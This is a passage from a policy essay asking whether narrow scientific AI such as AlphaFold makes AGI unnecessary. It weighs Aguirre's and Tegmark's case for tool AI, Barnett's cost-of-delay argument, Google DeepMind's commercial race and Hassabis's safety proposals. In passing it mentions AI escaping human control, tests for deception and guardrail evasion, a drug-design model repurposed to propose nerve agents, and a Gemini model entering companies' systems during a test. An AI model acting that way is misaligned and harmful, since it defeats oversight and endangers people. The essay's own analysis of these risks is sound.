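David Baker's group at the University of Washington came a distant second to AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) described RoseTTAFold, the group's response to AlphaFold 2. It was published about seven months after the contest, on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's own paper on AlphaFold 2. Most of its 32 authors worked at universities. One was Nick Grishin, the contest assessor who had wondered whether DeepMind was cheating.

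RoseTTAFold works on three descriptions of a protein: the alignment of related sequences, a table of distances between pairs of amino acids, and three-dimensional coordinates. Information passes among all three throughout the calculation, whereas AlphaFold 2 refines its two tables first and then builds the shape. According to *AI-driven insights into protein misfolding and innate immunity in neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 review, RoseTTAFold gives reliable predictions relatively quickly and with less computing power. AlphaFold 2 remained more accurate, but RoseTTAFold could also model groups of proteins. *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* credits this with prompting DeepMind to release a version of AlphaFold that could do the same.

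So a university group could build a program of this kind without an AGI laboratory's resources, but it is much less clear that one would have done so first. Baker's group knew from the contest that the problem could be solved, and DeepMind had outlined its method there. Researchers with that knowledge can avoid most of the approaches that would fail. *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* describes the group as studying many network designs in the light of AlphaFold 2's success, and *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* calls RoseTTAFold "inspired by AlphaFold", though with a distinct design.

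Protein structure prediction would still have been improving without DeepMind. Several academic groups had overtaken AlphaFold 1 by 2020, and the attention mechanism used in AlphaFold 2 was publicly available. It seems reasonable to guess that structures of similar accuracy would have arrived three to ten years later. That delay would have been a real loss to biologists, but a much smaller one than never having the structures.

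Research on general methods keeps improving narrow tools. ESMFold, a later program from Meta, applies a language model to protein sequences without needing an alignment of related sequences. It is less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but up to 60 times faster on short sequences, and Meta's researchers used it to predict 617 million structures. This is a good reason to study general learning methods but not to finish building AGI, since both AlphaFold and ESMFold were developed without it.

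### The case for tool AI

Some opponents of AGI cite AlphaFold in support of their own position. The physicist Aguirre (2023) argued for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. He develops an alternative in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, where he attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and very high capability. He considers a system with only one of these properties a fairly safe tool, and thinks developers could manage a system with two if they took great care. He argues that they should not build one with all three until they can guarantee that it is safe.

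Aguirre answers premise 4 by arguing that science already has plenty of general intelligence. "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist," he writes, because "we have those!" He would give biologists and chemists powerful tools instead. By his figure, AlphaFold took a 100,000th of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4. (DeepMind's published training times and outside estimates for GPT-4 suggest a smaller but still very large ratio of several thousand.) A limit on the size of training runs could therefore rule out AGI and allow programs like AlphaFold.

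Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the same case more bluntly. Within about a week of the award, Tegmark (2024) wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that "Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize". He is right that the prize honoured a narrow system, but he also said it won for its potential to revolutionise medicine, which isn't what the committee said. In a talk in Lisbon that November, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). Many people raised their hands when he asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases, but he saw no hands when he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), a machine-written summary of a later talk, he listed AlphaFold among the controllable tools. Aguirre and Tegmark both help to run the Future of Life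 Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, so their views are not fully independent.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an earlier version of this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He suggested that developers could meet people's needs with "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. One of the services would be developing new services. Drexler thought such a collection could eventually do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, without anyone building a single agent with goals of its own. His proposal is less opposed to AGI than Aguirre's and Tegmark's, because he expected the collection as a whole to be generally intelligent and cared mainly about how its makers put it together.

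Aguirre admits that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost." He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still build AGI later, but may not get another chance if they rush and lose control of it.

### What specialised tools leave to people

Most decisions in medical research lack the clear objective and the archive of correct answers that AlphaFold had. A biologist has to decide which of several explanations for a disease is worth two years of work, notice that a result from immunology bears on a problem in neurology, and figure out why an experiment failed. Nobody can train a specialised program on a hundred thousand solved examples of such decisions. If these are the steps that slow medical research, twenty more programs like AlphaFold would speed up only the easier parts.

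The economist Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argued that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He was replying to Guy Raveh, who had suggested in a comment on one of Barnett's essays that developers could speed up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as plants for liquefying helium in bulk. Better medical AI alone would have the same limitation, whereas general agents could help build the factories and supply chains as well as make the discovery.

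A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AGI might bring a cure for cancer forward from, for illustration, 2200 to 2040, even if trials still took years. The reader adds that with so much skilled labour available, people might also find ways to show that a drug works without human trials. Any substitute for trials would itself need to be checked against patient outcomes.

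Companies are already combining specialised models with more general ones. When it announced its $5 billion funding round in November 2026, Isomorphic Labs said it uses its drug design models together with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. This suggests that AlphaFold's successors work better when something directs them. But the company has not said how autonomous the agents are, and they are evidently not AGI.

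Aguirre could accept most of this, because his "tools" include more than narrow AI. He would allow general-purpose models of roughly human ability, and very capable ones that only answer questions, as long as people make the important decisions. A biologist who asks Gemini to suggest ten explanations for a failed experiment is using a tool in his sense. So recent evidence that general-purpose models help scientists does not yet show that science needs AGI. OpenAI's mathematics model is a harder case for him because it is very capable and seems to have needed little direction, so it comes close to having all three of his dangerous properties.

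The MRI example also supports a weaker conclusion than Barnett draws from it. People eventually built the helium plants and the scanners without any AI. AGI might have helped them do so decades earlier, and a patient's life can depend on that, but the example doesn't show that AGI was necessary.

### The price of waiting

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI if it lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in that decade. His estimate is too high, since a little over 60 million people die each year from all causes, or a little over 600 million in ten years, and no medicine could save all of them.

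His method is still useful with a lower number. He counts only people alive today, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million expected deaths (1% of 8 billion). Suppose that a ten-year delay would lower the risk by one point, and that AGI would save 300 million people in that decade. The delay would then cause far more deaths than it prevented. But if tools could save 200 million of those people without AGI, the delay would cause only 100 million deaths, close to the number it prevented. These inputs are invented, and someone who also cares about future generations would put a much higher value on avoiding extinction. But the example shows that the harm from waiting for AGI depends on how much people can do without it, which is the question in premise 4.

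### Whether tools are safer

Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control" and that helps people to achieve specific goals. Tool AI is therefore controllable by definition, but a developer can't tell from the definition which systems qualify. Suppose a company connects a program that reads papers, a program that designs molecules and a robotic laboratory, and puts a capable agent in charge of them. Each tool is narrow, but the whole system may be general, capable and autonomous. Tegmark writes that research on controlling such hybrids is in "an extremely primitive state". Aguirre concedes in a footnote to *Keep The Future Human* that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

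Both propose using mathematical proof. In Tegmark's version, people write down exactly what a tool must do, and a powerful AI that nobody trusts writes the program along with a proof that it meets the specification. People then need only check the proof, which is much easier than finding it. This could work well for software with a precise job, such as a switch that always shuts a system down. It would be less useful for medical work, because nobody can write a complete specification of what makes a drug safe in the human body.

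Ordinary supervision may be more practical in medicine than in faster fields. If a chemist spends a day approving each of twenty rounds of design, she adds less than a month to a project that will spend years in trials. A company would save little time by letting an agent order chemicals or start animal tests without approval. It might do so anyway to save on salaries or to beat a rival, so safety would depend on companies keeping the supervision in place.

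Barnett doubts that anyone can separate usefulness from danger. He argues that people worry about general agents because such agents would be so good at speeding up technology. This is convincing for an AI that could replace an entire research staff, since it would need to plan, spend money and deal with people. It is less convincing for AI built for particular tasks, such as AlphaFold, which has been very useful to biologists without raising fears of an AI takeover.

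A narrow tool can still be dangerous if misused. In *Which Future?* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful technology, Nielsen argues that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". His main example is AI for designing biological systems. Doctors already use modified viruses to deliver gene therapies, and better design tools would help them, but the same knowledge could help someone do harm. Nielsen thinks the safeguards on early models of this kind are weak, and expects some organisations to build versions without any. Choosing tools over AGI would do little to reduce this risk, and AGI would not remove it, since people could misuse that too. Aguirre accepts that access to tools needs to be limited, but compares the difference in safety between tools and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

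### The slower path Hassabis wanted

Hassabis's best-known remark on this subject is that he wishes AI had stayed in the laboratory while researchers built more systems like AlphaFold. He told the Guardian this in 2025, and Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) reprints the interview. Clubic attributed the remark to his 2026 interview with Abram, but Abram was reading his earlier words back to him.

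In his fuller answer, in the transcript of Huge Conversations, he described the same joint effort modelled on CERN that he later outlined at Stanford, but told Abram it might have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". He said researchers could have built "many types of AlphaFolds and Isomorphics while we're building AGI", which might have led to cures for cancer and new energy sources and materials.

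He wanted to build AGI and more specialised systems like AlphaFold at the same time, with the specialised systems using general algorithms from the AGI work, rather than leave AGI until afterwards. AGI was still the whole purpose of the joint effort. The plan resembles the single careful project that DeepMind's founders had hoped for.

Even so, he concedes much of premise 4, for energy and materials as well as medicine. He was also prepared to wait as long for AGI as Tegmark, one of its leading critics, who writes that if humanity needs "another couple of decades" to build beneficial AGI, it will be worth the wait.

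Tegmark and Hassabis disagree about whether waiting is still possible. Tegmark thinks governments could stop the race with safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, because no government wants to lose power to a machine. Hassabis told Abram that people have to deal with the world as they find it. He had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before AI mastered language, but transformers and some reinforcement learning were enough, and ChatGPT's success then started a commercial race. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he wants regulation quick enough to keep up with AI.

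He also sees advantages in the way things have gone: progress is faster, the public can try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss. These are reasons to release AI early, but they don't show that the scientific benefits had to come from AGI.

### A test case: Chagas disease

Hassabis mentions Chagas disease, among other neglected diseases, when he explains how AlphaFold can help researchers with little money. A parasite causes it, and insects spread it, mostly in Latin America. About 7 million people have it, and up to a third of them develop heart damage, often decades after infection. The two existing drugs date from around 1970 and have unpleasant side effects.

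Researchers have already tried an approach that specialised tools would make easier. The parasite needs a particular enzyme to build its membranes, and an antifungal drug called posaconazole blocks it. By 2010, structural biologists had determined the enzyme's structure with the drug attached. Israel Molina and colleagues tested posaconazole in patients and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. The parasite disappeared from patients' blood during treatment, but more than 80% of those on posaconazole later tested positive again, compared with 38% of those on one of the old drugs. AlphaFold could not have prevented this failure, because researchers already knew the enzyme's structure and had a drug that fitted it.

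A new project might go through these steps:

| Step | What specialised tools can do | What needs general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why parasites survive treatment | search genetic and laboratory data | thinking of an explanation and a way to test it |
| Choose a protein to attack | predict which proteins the parasite needs | weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence |
| Find the protein's shape | nearly all of it | very little |
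| Design a molecule that binds to it | most of it, with laboratory checks | deciding which compromises to accept |
| Look for side effects | compare the molecule with some 20,000 human proteins | judging which warnings matter |
| Test it in cells and animals | analyse images and measurements | working out what went wrong |
| Run human trials | help to select patients and doses | winning patients' trust and handling emergencies |
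| Reach the patients | forecast where cases are likely | funding, training and persuading people |

The middle steps don't require AGI. They form the kind of design loop that IsoDDE is meant to run. Hassabis told Abram that checking a compound against the body's other proteins would take hours at most.

The first step does require general ability, though not necessarily AGI. Biologists have since found that some of the parasites seem to go dormant, which may be how they outlast a drug. Someone had to suspect this and design an experiment to look for it. Current general-purpose models can already suggest ideas of this kind, and people can choose among them.

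The argument for AGI is stronger for Chagas disease than for a disease like breast cancer, which thousands of scientists already study. Few people work on Chagas disease, because the patients are poor. An AGI that was cheap to run could do the work of the missing experts at every step that involves thinking. Governments and charities could also hire more scientists, but in fifty years they have not hired enough.

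Neither would make the trials much shorter. In the largest trial of benznidazole, the better of the two old drugs, researchers followed 2,854 patients with heart damage for more than five years. The drug reduced the amount of parasite in their blood but did not significantly slow the heart disease, possibly because treatment came too late. Treating people earlier would mean finding them before they feel ill. Most people with the infection don't know they have it, so somebody has to go to their villages and test their blood.

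## How the mission justifies frontier work inside Google

A person can believe that AGI would bring cures sooner and still object to how companies are building it. Premise 5 of the argument from AlphaFold is that the benefits justify the risks of building such systems now and in this way. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "this way" has meant a commercial race. Hassabis has competed hard in that race while warning that it is dangerous. He has some good reasons for staying in it, but AlphaFold does little to support the hardest part of his case, because it is evidence of how much good AI can do and the dispute is mostly about how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

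### DeepMind after ChatGPT

Mallaby went to see Hassabis when ChatGPT was going viral and asked him how he felt. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis answered, "This is war," and said OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". A LessWrong *Book review* quotes a similar remark from Mallaby's biography, "This is wartime", which the book seems to place about five months after ChatGPT's release. Hassabis may have said it twice, or Mallaby may have misremembered the date when he spoke to the Council.

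In *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of the same biography, Knowles (2026) writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by declaring a "code red" and demanding that DeepMind build a large language model, which became Gemini. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The two groups had competed for years and worked eight time zones apart, so Mallaby thinks most business schools would have predicted chaos. By his account, the merged laboratory instead overtook OpenAI in two and a half years.

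Hassabis now had to supply models to the rest of Google. He told Fortune that Google DeepMind was the company's "engine room" and that he was proud to have restored a culture of releasing products quickly. It took 12 to 18 months to rebuild Google's systems so that new models could go straight into Search, YouTube and Chrome. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

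Knowles thinks Hassabis would rather use AI against disease and climate change than to help people write shorter emails. That is probably true, but when Kantrowitz asked him about Google's products in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Hassabis called email his "number one pain point" at work and said he would love AI to make it go away. He also said Google had "no current plans" for advertisements in the Gemini app, because people have to trust that an assistant is working for them.

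Some of the laboratory's scientists left because of the change. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic in June 2026. In August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, who also oversees Gemini, took over its daily running from Hassabis. Nolan (2026) writes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring followed model delays and a string of departures.

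### Limits on publishing and the end of the weapons pledge

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Google has since become more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made other papers harder to get approved. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer work today. Google DeepMind still publishes a lot, and any company would hesitate to share its best ideas with rivals. But much of AlphaFold's benefit came from its release, so a laboratory that keeps more of its work secret can't assume that its next discovery will do as much good.

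Google also dropped one of its two promises about weapons. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published company-wide principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change in a blog post, writing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

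In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) pointed out that Google was selling the American and Israeli militaries services that included DeepMind's AI, and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to build AGI. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted, and that anyone could now download AI models nearly as good as the best. He wanted Google to concentrate on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

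These are serious arguments, and many people who dislike weapons would accept some of them. Hassabis was less convincing when he said that "nothing's changed" about Google's principles because the benefits still have to "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm. Google had replaced a flat ban with its own executives' judgement. The founders' other attempts to bind Google had failed by 2021. This one, which they won when rival buyers wanted DeepMind, lasted about ten years.

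### The claim that products pay for science

Hassabis's defence of working at the frontier inside Google has three main steps:

1. Science like AlphaFold is expensive, and successful products pay for it.
2. A laboratory at the frontier can make the whole industry safer.
3. If Google withdrew, its rivals would carry on without it.

He stated the first step to Fortune, saying that Google DeepMind can only afford projects like AlphaFold, and give away the results, if it also succeeds commercially.

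AlphaFold is weak evidence for this. Google paid for it between 2016 and 2020, before it had a chatbot to sell. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $40 billion in 2020, mostly from advertising, and was spending nearly a billion dollars a year on all of DeepMind's research. So advertising, an older and much less dangerous product, funded the best-known example of AI's benefits.

Hassabis can reply that Google Search may not last. If people start asking a rival's chatbot instead of searching Google, Google will lose the advertising money too. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he told Fortune. That risk is a good reason for Google to build assistants that people want to use, but a weaker reason to build AGI, since an assistant can be very profitable without doing everything the human mind can do.

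Products can also take resources away from science. Hassabis has said that even Google lacked the computing power for two frontier projects, so scientists and Gemini engineers may well compete for the same chips. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google could afford to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars" on models. But AlphaFold 2's final training run took eleven days on a modest number of chips. If science needs only a small part of what Google spends on frontier work, Google needs another justification for the rest.

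Outsiders can't tell how small that part is from Alphabet's annual accounts, which include the cost of developing general AI models in shared expenses and give no separate figure for scientific projects. Alphabet could support Hassabis's argument by publishing the shares of Google DeepMind's computing power and staff that go to science each year. Rising shares would suggest that products were paying for more science. Even then, some of the science could pay for itself, as Isomorphic has shown by raising billions from outside investors.

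### Influence from the frontier

Hassabis has used his position to press for safety. In 2023 he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that Britain hold an international conference on AI safety and invite China. Sunak held it that November at Bletchley Park. Mallaby says it produced no concrete result but started a conversation, and that Britain, the United States and a few other countries then set up national AI safety institutes. A DeepMind scientist became chief scientist of the British institute.

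In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. It would test models for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, and update the tests perhaps every quarter. The laboratories would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass. Companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

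Fortune (2026) compared the idea to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and reported that Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had endorsed it. A professor with the same plan would probably have received less attention from them. But Geoffrey Hinton drew a lot of attention to the risks of AI in 2023 by leaving Google so that he could speak freely. Like Hinton, Hassabis has a Nobel Prize, and people would listen to him if he left.

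Endorsing a plan also doesn't constrain a company until somebody enforces it. Mallaby, who believes that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the head of a laboratory doesn't "have much agency to deliver safety". If two laboratories are careful and eight are not, the world is hardly safer. His example was Dario Amodei, who refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Mallaby thinks Hassabis prefers to choose carefully when to push for safety and to do it privately, which avoids such defeats but makes his influence hard for others to measure.

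The race has also put pressure on Google's conduct. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. That August, 60 British MPs and peers accused the company in an open letter of breaking a commitment it made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and it had published a report on the model some weeks after the release. The harm was probably small, but a laboratory that wants to set an example for the industry should publish such reports early.

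Hassabis hopes the market will reward developers who make reliable AI systems because, he told Fortune, banks, insurers and health companies will want guarantees about how a system behaves. It probably will where an unreliable system would hurt the customer, but a bank has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a stranger using the same model to design a toxin. Hassabis also told his Stanford Graduate School of Business audience that the race was a "prisoners' dilemma", which rewards the less careful company. That can be true even if customers reward reliability, and it applies to the dangers that worry him most.

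### Leaving the race to others

Mallaby struggled with how to judge Hassabis, who calls AI dangerous and keeps making it more powerful. That could be called hypocrisy, but Mallaby said it "wouldn't improve matters" if Hassabis left to do theoretical physics at Princeton, so continuing to work on AI might be a legitimate choice.

This is a good defence of one person's decision to keep his job, but it applies less well to Google's decision to compete, because Google is one of the few companies with enough computers and researchers to lead the race. When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red", much as Google had three years earlier. Each company gave the other a reason to hurry. If Google had released weaker models or released them later, OpenAI might have felt less pressure, although it would still have faced competition from Anthropic and Chinese laboratories.

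Nobody knows how large this effect is. The argument that others will carry on anyway is weaker for Google DeepMind than for a small laboratory whose departure nobody would notice. Its rivals can make the same argument, and they can all be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even if they would all be safer stopping together.

The best version of Hassabis's position accepts this. He won't stop alone, but he wants someone to create the conditions in which everyone could slow down. That is consistent, and what Google does when an opportunity comes will test it. His plan also needs rival companies and governments to act together, probably in far less time than they have for climate change. Yet he told Perrigo that people would not "get collective action together quick enough" to deal with climate change, which is why he puts his hopes in technology.

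### What Hassabis has said about risk and pace

Perrigo first interviewed Hassabis in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said in the resulting profile, Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and he thought AI was close to making tools that could badly damage civilisation. Within months, however, DeepMind was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT.

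In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed too. The statement gave no probability, so people who thought the risk was 1% and people who thought it was 50% could both sign it.

In Perrigo's second interview in 2025, Hassabis described two main dangers. People might use AI to do harm, and AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves might escape human control. Asked whether the second was likely, he said that "the risks are unknown". He took the disagreement among leading scientists as a sign that nobody knew enough to put a number on it. He saw some evidence that controlling AI might be easier than the pessimists feared, but he still thought the risk was significant. He also compared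 AI to "the cavalry", coming to rescue a society that couldn't solve its problems without it.

Those two answers are hard to reconcile with the standard he had just applied to military work, that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Nobody can show that a benefit outweighs a risk of unknown size. Hassabis could rightly say that people often have to act before they can measure a danger, but he would then be making a judgement under deep uncertainty, and other well-informed people could reasonably make the opposite one.

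In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access, and that companies agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. In a post quoted in full in The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He linked it to his own proposal for a standards body. The post did not commit Google to any of Amodei's steps, whereas Anthropic had promised to take the first one on its own.

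Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. It was unclear whether competition law would let the companies coordinate. Senator Bernie Sanders thought slowing down was not enough and wanted a pause.

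Hassabis came close to rejecting premise 5 as it stands when he backed Amodei, because someone who wants the whole industry to slow down can't also think that AGI's benefits justify building it at the present pace. He still believes those benefits are worth considerable risk.

### Why large benefits don't settle the question

To decide whether to build AGI, people need to know at least how good a success would be, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how likely each is. AlphaFold is evidence about how good a success would be. If it had led to ten approved medicines by now, AGI's likely benefits would look larger, but nobody would have learned anything about whether engineers can control a system more capable than they are. AlphaFold predicts molecular structures and has no plans of its own, so its good behaviour is no guide to how such a system would behave.

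Some evidence of AI's benefits is also evidence of danger, because the same ability can be used to help or to harm. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They did this only on a computer, and making such a substance is much harder than designing it. But a program that was better at designing drugs would probably have been better at designing poisons too.

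People have to use other evidence to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe: tests for dangerous abilities, research on what goes on inside models, and accidents. For example, Google has confirmed that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test.

### The cost of delay

Defenders of rapid development, such as Barnett, answer that delay would also lead to the deaths of people whom AGI might have saved. Amodei says he feels this urgency personally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without a great medical advance. Such a patient can rationally accept a high risk. Although Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, in many of his scenarios he favours moving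 quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

Critics reply that the argument assumes developers know how to build AGI safely. If AGI kills everyone, nobody receives the cures, including the people the developers were hurrying to help. And if a few years of safety research would make AGI much safer, most patients who could wait that long for a cure would choose to wait.

Barnett's method of comparing expected deaths can show how much depends on this last point. Suppose that AGI would save 30 million lives a year, half of all deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if companies build AGI now and *q* the chance if they wait a year. Building now leads to *p* × 8 billion expected deaths. Waiting costs 30 million lives during the year, followed by a chance *q* of losing everyone who is left. Waiting saves lives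 overall if

(*p* − *q*) × 8 billion > 30 million × (1 − *q*).

The last factor is there because some of the people who die during the wait would otherwise have died in the catastrophe.

| Risk that remains after a year's wait | Reduction in risk needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.34 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.19 percentage points |

On these invented figures, a year's delay would be worth the loss of 30 million lives if it lowered the risk by about a third of a percentage point. Someone who expects AGI to extend healthy lives by many decades, as Bostrom thinks possible, would need a larger reduction to accept the delay.

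The defenders are right that waiting isn't automatically safer. If safety researchers learned nothing useful in that year, or if only the careful companies waited, the risk might not fall at all, and the people who died would have lost their chance of a cure for nothing. Amodei supports a slower pace on the condition that "we use the time we gain well". Whether a year of work would make AGI even a third of a percentage point safer is a question about safety research, and having 200 million protein structures doesn't help a biologist answer it.
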